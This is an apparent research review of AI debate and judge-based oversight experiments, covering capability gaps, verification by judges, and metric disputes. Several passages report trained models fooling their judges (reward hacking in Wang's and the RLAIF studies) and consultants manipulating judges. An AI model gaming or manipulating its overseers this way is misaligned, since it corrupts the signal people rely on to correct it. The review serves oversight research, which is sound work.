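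For debate, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% when the target is 400 points above the first supervisor, even with the best number of steps. As the gap widens further, the rate approaches 50%, which a judge can reach by tossing a coin. The estimates for the other games are between 9.4% and 13.5%, but a random player almost never wins those games, so debate's higher figure does not make it a better method of oversight.

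The figure for debate is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart and no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. The calculation also assumes that the straight lines continue and that the result of one step does not affect the next. Because the debaters' line is almost flat, a low success rate in this model comes mainly from a weak judge, so the curve largely shows the effect of the judge's ability rather than of the gap.

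### One judge, several debaters

Another way to vary the gap is to keep the same judge and change the debaters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini as the judge on school mathematics questions and three stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, as the debaters. To widen the gap further, the researchers also ran the two Claude models with a calculator, which the judge did not have.

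They call their measure of how much a method rewards the truth the agent score difference. The version with logarithms becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer a probability of zero, so for the trial they used squared errors instead. Their formula then simplifies to

2 × (probability of the true answer when a model argues for it − probability of the false answer when a model argues for it)

If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.4. The highest possible score is 2.

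| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

For the unaided judge, the two probabilities add up to one, so a score of 1.24 means that it gave the right answer a probability of about 0.81 on average. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the figure was only slightly higher, at about 0.85. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, even though the main difference between the two was that the judge could question the consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer that the conversation gave the consultant more opportunity to manipulate the judge.

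The truth had a larger advantage when the debaters were more persuasive. The judge was the same in every case, so this is the opposite of what the gap account predicts. But the trend is based on five kinds of debater and 100 questions, and part of it follows from how persuasiveness was defined. The researchers assumed in their measure that a debater will more often argue for whichever side earns it a higher score, so a debater that does much better with the truth automatically gets a higher persuasiveness rating.

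Evidence from judging without debate suggests that the strength of the supervised model does matter, which counts against explaining the results by the judge's strength alone. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), one model solves a problem and another decides whether the solution is right. Verifiers caught fewer of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. GPT-4o's advantage over a weaker verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, also shrank as the solutions came from stronger models.

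An opponent who points out errors might make up for this, which would fit the flat line for debaters in Engels and colleagues' results. But neither study compares the same judge on the same solutions with and without an opponent.

### Varying both the model and the judge

Wang used a crossed design that can separate the two accounts, but the training involved no debate or critic. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Their reward depended on how confident a judge model was that an answer was correct. The judge received the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer. The experiment used eight judges from several model families, in 12 combinations of model and judge.

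Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. The judges scored between 0.68 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The main outcome is the fooled fraction, which shows how many of the wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at the start it has come to accept:

(share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) ÷ (1 − share accepted at the start)

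The largest Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 47% later, so its fooled fraction was (0.47 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or about 0.37.

Judges accepted more and more answers during training, but the models' accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any combination. The larger model learned little mathematics from the judge's approval, whereas its accuracy rose by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it from an answer key instead. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy is weaker evidence about the judges.

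More accurate judges ended with lower fooled fractions. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares only the order of the combinations, was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The fooled fraction's correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 when they judged the same model.

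Wang also chose two pairs of combinations in advance. The gap in this experiment is the difference between the log-odds of the judge's AUC and the log-odds of the model's accuracy. The judge was usually ahead of the model in training, so a larger gap should have protected the judge.

| Model and judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps until half fooled | Final fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
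| Pair 1: 0.5B model, Qwen 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Pair 1: 1.5B model, Qwen 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Pair 2: 0.5B model, Qwen 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Pair 2: 1.5B model, Qwen 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the model being trained fooled its judge sooner and more thoroughly when the judge had the larger lead, which is the opposite of what the gap account predicts. The judge that held out longer had the higher AUC, even though it faced the stronger model.

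Wang nevertheless could not formally separate the accounts, because only two models were trained and, for each, the gap rises and falls with the judge's AUC. The 95% interval for the difference between the two measures' correlations with the fooled fraction runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Wang also added the comparison of final fooled fractions in the two pairs after seeing the earlier results, and ran each combination only two to four times.

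A larger problem for sandwiching is that the judge was at least as large as the model it judged in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was a 0.6-billion-parameter judge paired with the larger model, but it came from a newer family and was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the model's 61%. This judge and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge judging the same model both ended up almost completely fooled, which left no room for a wider gap to make things worse. The experiment therefore favours the judge account when the judge is close to the model or ahead of it, but doesn't show what happens when the judge is far behind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did use a weaker judge, and models exploited it faster when the researchers weakened it further, as both accounts predict.

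*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the sizes of the model and its judge over a wider range, again without debate. Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters learned to write stories, and judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose the better of two stories at each training step. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on readers' votes on Reddit, rated the results.

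With judges that gave their verdict immediately, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote higher-rated stories the larger its judge was, even once the judge was larger than the writer. Matching the writer's size was therefore not enough to get the full benefit of a better judge. Across the runs with these judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points, and doubling the writer's size with a gain of about 176. With judges that reasoned before answering, the gains were about 116 and 119 points. Larger writers thus did better under the same judge, whereas they should have done worse if only the gap mattered. However, larger models also write better stories to begin with, which could hide an increase in exploitation.

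One result does fit the gap account. When the judges reasoned before answering, the largest writer's rating peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined, while the two smallest writers improved almost to the end of training, at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but their data do not show that this was the cause.

The experiment also casts doubt on using accuracy to evaluate judges. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately, but they produced writers with lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. However, the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the ratings came from a model that also answered immediately. Another AI model compared some of the stories and preferred those from the immediate judges' writers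 in only 42 of 80 cases.

### Is there a minimum level of ability?

The judge account could mean that judging improves steadily with ability, or that debate helps only once a judge's ability passes some threshold. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) aims to rank models by how well they debate. Seven judges each decided a tournament between the same four debaters. In each debate, one debater defended the official answer to a question from MMLU-Pro, and the other had to invent and defend an alternative.

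The table shows the percentage of its debates that each debater won.

| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 63.7 | 42.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.7 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 20.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 67.3 | 63.3 | 42.3 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the test questions | 56.3 | 55.7 | 49.0 | 39.0 |
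| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 49.7 |

Six judges ranked the four debaters in the same order, and only the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could not tell them apart. This apparent threshold in judge capability came from a formatting problem. Mistral 7B repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, and the software then awarded the debate to the side with the official answer. Each debater had been on that side in half of its debates, so all four won about half. The result shows that a judge must be able to follow instructions, but not whether Mistral 7B could weigh the arguments.

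The two Llama judges are more informative. They ranked the debaters in the same order as the larger judges did, but with much smaller differences between debaters. Among these judges, the ability to tell debaters apart therefore seems to weaken gradually rather than vanish at one point. The smaller differences may be partly due to the rules, which also awarded undecided debates to the official answer.

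Cao and Zhao's conclusion that weaker models can reliably evaluate stronger ones holds for ranking debaters, which is much easier than deciding a single debate correctly. Each debater took part in 300 debates per judge, so a judge only slightly better than chance could still get the order right. An oversight method that rewards individual answers needs far more reliable verdicts than ranking does.

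*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested individual verdicts with a wide capability gap. The study collected 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed about a difficult question and exactly one was right. Over five turns, each model defended its answer to a much weaker judge, either GPT-4o mini or Gemma 3 4B. The judges were right 19.6% of the time unaided and 49.2% after debate. The rise is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who knows the two disputed answers can guess and be right half the time. Always choosing the answer from the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time.

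The researchers also let the two models revise their answers to try to reach agreement, a method they call disagreement resolution. This raised accuracy to 62.1%, but the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the models' agreed answer in all but two of 607 cases. The improvement came from the models, and the judge added almost no oversight.

For one pair of models, Jiang and colleagues added a stronger judge, GPT-4, and grouped the judges by how well they did unaided. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, while debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. Better judges could apparently make more use of the conflicting arguments, though the capability gap was also smaller for them.

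Another comparison in the same results holds the gap roughly constant. On 101 questions from GPQA, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B each got 22.8% right unaided. After judging debates between the same two debaters, GPT-4o mini was right 69.2% of the time and Gemma 46.8%. With the other pair of debaters, the judges again had almost the same unaided accuracy on GPQA, and GPT-4o mini finished 14 points ahead. If unaided accuracy measures the gap, two judges equally far behind the debaters gained very different amounts from debate.

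The comparison is imperfect because both judges were close to guessing on these four-option questions, and equal scores may hide differences in what they knew. GPT-4o mini's advantage as a judge on GPQA was not apparent from its ability to solve the questions alone, and it did not carry over to Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions. There, GPT-4o mini chose the right answer after only about a third of the debates, less often than Gemma and less often than choosing between the two answers at random would have.

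## Transcript studies of whether judges check arguments or defer to them

A judge's score shows whether a debate helped, but not whether the judge checked the arguments, trusted whichever speaker seemed more reliable, or ignored the arguments altogether. Researchers have therefore begun to read the reasoning that judges write with their verdicts. In the main study of this kind, the judges that gained from debate nearly always did some checking of their own, while those that gained nothing often just summarised the debate. The evidence that checking caused the gains is weaker than the evidence that it accompanied them.

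### What the deliberation hypothesis predicts

According to the deliberation hypothesis, debate does not help when the judge cannot check and weigh arguments for itself, however good the debaters are. Khan and colleagues proposed this hypothesis in 2024 after their failed test with Claude 2 as the judge. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako drew a similar conclusion from their own failed debates, writing that "the bottleneck is judge capability, not information provision".

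Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that weak AI models used as judges in place of people may reason about arguments so poorly that their verdicts become a very noisy training signal. The paper credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability, and notes that only experiments with people can show whether people are above it.

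The hypothesis predicts that better debaters will not help a judge that cannot check what they say, but that better checking will help even if the speeches stay the same. It also predicts that a judge that gains from debate can reject a bad argument from a debater who is usually right. If judges that never check gained as much as judges that do, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would be incomplete if a judge checked carefully and heard the sound arguments it needed, but still gained nothing.

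A judge can become more accurate just by deferring to a critic, so a rise in accuracy is not enough to confirm that the judge is checking arguments. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone and a critic is right 90% of the time. The judge can reach 90% by copying the critic's verdicts without following the reasoning. That would be useful while the critic is honest, but the judge would have no defence against a critic that lied.

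A lack of improvement is ambiguous too. Khan and colleagues pointed out that a judge that can see the whole problem may rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate. Its score would stay the same even if it were good at weighing arguments.

### What judges' errors looked like in earlier studies

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts that people gave in their main experiment, which used stories hidden from the judges, and found that the debaters were usually at fault. An error could have several causes. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of these debates and had not answered its opponent properly in 26%. The judge had misread or overlooked something in 25% and had made an invalid logical step in only 2%.

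Khan and colleagues' AI judges, however, showed signs of not weighing the arguments. Some verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident in about a quarter of the debates where its verdict changed, although a judge that found both arguments equally strong should have been about 50% confident. Weaker judges were more sensitive to the order and more easily misled by trivial features of one side's argument.

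Elasky and Nakasako gave judges access to all the information and tested them on programming problems and puzzles from the original ARC-AGI. GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged copies of Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. Showing the judge the proposed answers without any speeches worked as well or better in nearly every case.

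The worst result came from programming debates in which two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program and the judge ruled on both. The judge accepted 30% of the wrong programs when it saw only the programs, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that the judge watched two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

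Later, with Goyal, they instead traced the 90% figure to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming problems, which came from a set called BigCodeBench. A review found at least one flaw in 646 of the original 1,140 problems. One problem asked for a series of dates that included both the start and end date. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten days, but the official test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked all three as wrong. Some of the judgements that seemed credulous may therefore have been correct.

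### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues chose problems with more dependable answers. They ran proposer-critic debates on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program must pass hidden tests, and on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where every cell of the grid must match the solution.

The judge assessed the answers in four formats: the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy), the answer with the critic's opening statement, and a full debate with two further rounds of speeches. The researchers kept the proposer's answers the same across formats wherever they could, so differences in the judge's score came from the other text it read.

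The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was after debate than after consultancy. One point is 0.01 on the macro-F1 scale.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
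| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are too large to be due to chance. The last two are indistinguishable from zero, but the study could easily have missed gains below about 3 points for gpt-oss-20B or 5 points for Qwen3-4B. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for Qwen3.5-35B was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate.

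The size of the capability gap does not predict which judges gained. Gemini 3 Flash was 50 percentage points behind its debaters and gained a lot, while Qwen3-4B was 13 points behind and gained nothing. Puzzles and code are hard to compare, but the gap doesn't predict gains on code alone either. Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B trailed their debaters by 8.5 and 8.7 points, and only Qwen3.5-35B gained.

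The judge's own ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. Of the three judges of code, only the one that solved the most problems alone gained. Judges may need a minimum level of ability to gain, and that level may differ by task, but three judges are too few to establish this.

Debate helped mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers. When Gemini 3 Flash judged from the answer alone, 13.3% of its verdicts accepted a wrong answer and 10.8% rejected a right one. Adding the proposer's defence cut wrongful rejections to 0.8% but raised wrongful acceptances to 18.3%. After a debate, wrongful acceptances fell to 8.3% and there were no wrongful rejections. The proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise correct rules but also made incorrect rules look better, and the critic gave the judge reasons to doubt the incorrect ones.

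### Two conditions for debate to help

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helped only when both the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

To measure the critic's advantage, the study scored its decisions to agree or disagree in the same way as the judge's verdicts, then compared its score with that of a judge that saw only the answer. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that gained and no better in the other two. Whether the debater model was better at checking answers than at solving problems did not help predict gains, because it was better at checking in all five pairs. It was right 60% to 74% of the time as a solver and 76% to 91% as a checker.

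To find out whether the judges checked the debaters' arguments or deferred to them, the researchers had another AI model, Claude Opus, read the verdicts and fill in a fixed questionnaire. It recorded verification when the judge did its own work, such as deriving a puzzle's rule from the examples, tracing a program step by step or building a counterexample. It recorded a shortcut when the judge only restated a debater's claim or gave a verdict without reasoning. It reviewed all the puzzle verdicts but only a sample of the code verdicts, with about 20 problems for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong verdict.

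The table shows how often the judge verified, counting only verdicts that were correct.

| Judge | Answer only (%) | Consultancy (%) | Critic's opening (%) | Full debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

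The two judges that gained nothing checked most answers when there was no critic. gpt-oss-20B verified the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have relied on the critic instead of using it to guide its own work. With samples of this size, each percentage on code could be off by 10 to 13 points, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is far larger than that.

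These percentages depend on a single AI reviewer, and no person checked its coding. The reviewer also came from the same model family as one of the judges, and that judge received almost perfect marks. Marking every judge too leniently would not produce the sharp drop for gpt-oss-20B, but a bias towards a particular style of reasoning might exaggerate the differences between judges.

Judges that checked the answer sometimes still accepted a wrong one. On puzzles, at least 89% of wrongful acceptances in every format came from judges that had adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer only against it. Such a judge can check carefully and still miss that the rule is wrong. On code, when gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B accepted wrong programs, they had nearly always taken a shortcut.

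### One debate that worked and one that failed

One of the programming problems asks for a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A node's subtree is that node and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. The proposer's program rejected totals below n but accepted totals from n to 2n − 2, which are also impossible.

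When Qwen3.5-35B saw only the program, it traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, ticked off each point and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge worked out the minimum again and then tried an input that neither debater had used, three nodes with a total of 3. The program would build a tree with subtree sizes of 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, not 3, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

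The judge did more here than trust a reliable critic, because the critic had approved in its opening the program's output for two nodes and a total of 2, which is also impossible.

In the debate that failed, gpt-oss-20B had to judge a program that takes a whole number n. For n = 0, the right answer is 1, but the program prints 4. In its last speech, the critic identified this input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge then wrote a table of test cases, which stated that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and would print 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

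Elasky and colleagues present this as a typical failure to check the critic's claim. The judge sided with the proposer, so it did not simply defer to the critic. It also produced something that looked like a check, which a reviewer who only skimmed the verdict might have counted as verification.

Stronger judges sometimes invented evidence too. In another programming debate, both debaters correctly defended a program that passed every test. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, overruled them, citing a bug that a line in the program explicitly prevents. Critics made similar mistakes. One skipped a step while tracing a correct program and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

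Critics wrongly objected to a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates but in less than 2% of puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule for a puzzle is easy to expose because it has to fit several worked examples. A false trace of a program can look convincing to a judge that does not run the program.

### Changing the judge, its instructions and the number of speeches

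The researchers then gave the Qwen3.5 code transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the stronger judge did better after consultancy, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.69 for the original judge. After debate, both judges scored between 0.83 and 0.84.

This result fits the condition that the critic must have more knowledge than the judge, but it gives little support to the idea that better judges get more out of arguments. If Qwen3.5-122B was better at weighing arguments, it should have corrected some of the critic's mistakes and scored higher after a debate than Qwen3.5-35B. It did not, perhaps because the judge and critic were now the same model and made the same errors.

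The judge's instructions also affected the results. The judge had to trace an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a program only after finding an input on which it failed, and accept when in doubt. Because Qwen3.5-35B had invented a bug, the researchers suspected that these rules were encouraging it to make up counterexamples. When they removed the rules, its score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate hardly changed. About half of debate's original 14-point gain over consultancy therefore came from instructions that lowered the judge's score when it had no critic.

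The simpler instructions made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, although part of the drop came from verdicts that could not be read. Telling a model to verify does not ensure that it verifies well, and the same wording can help one judge and harm another.

The speeches after the critic's opening added no measurable benefit. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. For Qwen3-4B, the extra speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but its macro-F1 did not improve.

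Adding a second consultant did not give the benefit of adding a critic. When two consultants each wrote and defended an answer, Qwen3.5-35B scored about the same as with one, and Qwen3-4B did worse. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend labelling answers with a procedure that needs less compute, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides.

The finding may not apply to models trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge. But when the proposer replied to the critic, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge was without a reply.

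### The mathematics results

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added more than 700 competition math problems for each of three pairs.

| Judge's macro-F1 on mathematics | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

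Debate beat consultancy for all three judges, although for Qwen3-4B the difference could be due to chance. But consultancy made every judge do worse than with the answer alone. Compared with that baseline, debate improved only Qwen3.5-35B. The score of gpt-oss-20B was almost unchanged, and Qwen3-4B lost 5 points.

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight judge-task pairs. The answer-only judge was the more demanding comparison, and debate beat it by a substantial margin in four pairs: both puzzle pairs, and Qwen3.5-35B on code and on mathematics.

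The fifth success against consultancy was gpt-oss-20B on mathematics. The same judge had gained nothing on code, where it rarely checked what the critic said. The post gives no verification rates for mathematics, so it is unclear whether gpt-oss-20B checked more there or whether the critic only undid the harm of a one-sided explanation.

Scoring mathematics by the final answer alone also doesn't show whether the critic checked the argument or was lucky. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the main experiments in their May paper for this reason. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number through a crucial step that it had not proved. The critic accepted the step without checking it, and the answer key counted the agreement as a success.

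### The dispute over macro-F1

Julian Michael, who had led the earlier study with human debaters, objected to the use of macro-F1 because it rewards judges that divide their verdicts more evenly between acceptance and rejection. In his example, two judges guess at random, one accepting half of the answers and the other 90%. If half of the answers are correct, the first gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges accept more answers, debate could score higher without giving the judge any information.

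Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite bias. On the puzzles, a judge that always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time without catching any errors. They also calculated that guessing at Qwen3.5-35B's acceptance rates on code would score 0.498 after a debate and 0.487 after consultancy, so the difference in acceptance rates explains only about 1 of the 14 points.

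They then reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Guessing gives 50% no matter how often the judge accepts, so Michael's objection doesn't apply to this metric. The table compares debate's gains over consultancy on each metric, in points.

| Judge and task | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
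|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, mathematics | 15.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.7 |

The first five gains are statistically significant on both accuracy and balanced accuracy, so they are not an artifact of using macro-F1. However, macro-F1 exaggerated the result for Qwen3.5-35B on mathematics, where balanced accuracy rose by less than half as much.

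Michael also objected that this is not adversarial debate. He thinks a critic that may agree and has no reason to mislead is closer to an assistant for the judge, and that research on scalable oversight needs to test debaters that try to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description but defended their design as a fair comparison with open consultancy. They said they wanted to train models in both kinds of debate.

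This limits what the transcripts can show about deliberation. The hypothesis is about whether the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one, but a judge that trusts a sincere and capable critic will usually do well without that ability.

### Did the judges check or copy?

A judge that always copied the critic's decision to agree or disagree would get the same score as the critic. The critic's scores below are calculated from the error rates in the May paper, and the judges' scores come from the update.

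| Macro-F1 | Critic | Judge with answer only | Judge with critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In four of the five pairs, the judge's final score was within about 2 points of its critic's. Copying the critic would therefore explain both the large gains and Qwen3-4B's lack of one, even if the judges verified nothing. The exception is gpt-oss-20B, which had the steepest drop in verification. Its score stayed at 0.77, whereas copying its critic would have lowered it to about 0.73, so it was not simply following the critic.

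Similar scores do not prove that the judges copied, because judge and critic could have been right about different problems. A better test is how judges decide when the critic is wrong. Elasky and colleagues report each judge's recall, or how many cases it decides correctly, for three pairs.

| Judge's recall | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
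| Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

They conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, and that "the judge's behavior is likely just rubber stamping". That conclusion is stronger than the results support. A judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of zero when the critic was wrong, but these judges still got about half of such cases right. Some of the drop probably also comes from harder problems, since a weaker model from the same family will often fail on the problems the critic gets wrong.

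Still, the judges often followed critics who were wrong. When a critic had spoken, Qwen3.5-35B did some work of its own in 97% to 98% of its correct verdicts on code, but its recall fell below one half when the critic was wrong. The verification rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show that the judge's own work would have caught the critic's mistakes.

The results for gpt-oss-20B raise a similar doubt. It verified far less often when it had a critic's input, but its macro-F1 on code hardly changed. Either the critic's information made up for the lost checks, or the checks had contributed little.

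Some transcripts show judges thinking independently. In one puzzle debate, the critic raised an objection to the proposer's answer and then dropped it. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, went back to the objection, tested it against all five worked examples and correctly rejected the answer. A judge that only copied the debaters could not have done this. But the researchers chose the case to illustrate success, so it is weak evidence of how often judges think independently.

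The design cannot separate the two conditions either. In the pairs where debate failed on code, the critic had no advantage and the judge stopped checking, so either problem could explain the failure. If a judge that only summarises still gained from a much better critic, verification would not be necessary for debate to help. Pairing a careful judge with a critic no better than itself would show whether checking is useful without superior information.

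Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs can suggest such a rule but not establish it. Each judge also came from the same developer as its debaters, and usually from the same model family. A judge may understand a related model's arguments more easily, but it may also share that model's blind spots. The researchers think shared blind spots are more likely, and they planned to test judges with debaters from other families.

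For practical use, they recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to measure whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Developers can do that for code and puzzles. For questions that no human can answer, developers would have to assume that the results carry over from easier ones.

### When checking misleads the judge

A judge that tries to check the debaters' arguments may do worse as a result. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds. Both debaters had a full description of the world. The judge could not see the description but could ask another model whether it supported a particular claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

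| Questions the judge could ask | Llama 3.3 70B judge (%) | Llama 3 8B judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 23.0 |

A few questions made both judges easier to fool, though some of the differences for the smaller judge could be due to chance. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 questions, but that result comes from only 39 debates.

The two judges tended to make mistakes for different reasons. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors occurred because the fact-checking model denied a claim that was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the model answered "no", which counted against the honest debater.

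About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors came from choosing the wrong claim to check. In these cases, it asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received confirmation, and then trusted that debater's whole case.

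## Human judges compared with AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested people and eight AI models as judges of debates from the same set. People became more accurate, while most of the models did not. If a wide capability gap stops debate from helping, we would expect the opposite, because people are probably further behind current debaters than most AI judges are. But people also began with far more wrong answers to correct, which accounts for much of the difference.

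### The same debates, judged by people and by models

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States banned the flights and so constrained an existing market. In the false one, it paid for exploratory research and then decided the technology was not viable.

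Each pair also tests a broader belief, in this case whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each debater had to argue from the broader belief that matched its statement, so that the two could not drift towards the same position. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote three speeches of up to 100 words each. They had no hidden text, but they knew many facts that the human judges did not, so the debates gave those judges information as well as reasoning.

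The 507 human judgments came from people recruited online, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. Participants first stated their broader belief, then chose one of the two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They chose again after reading the arguments. About half held the false broader belief.

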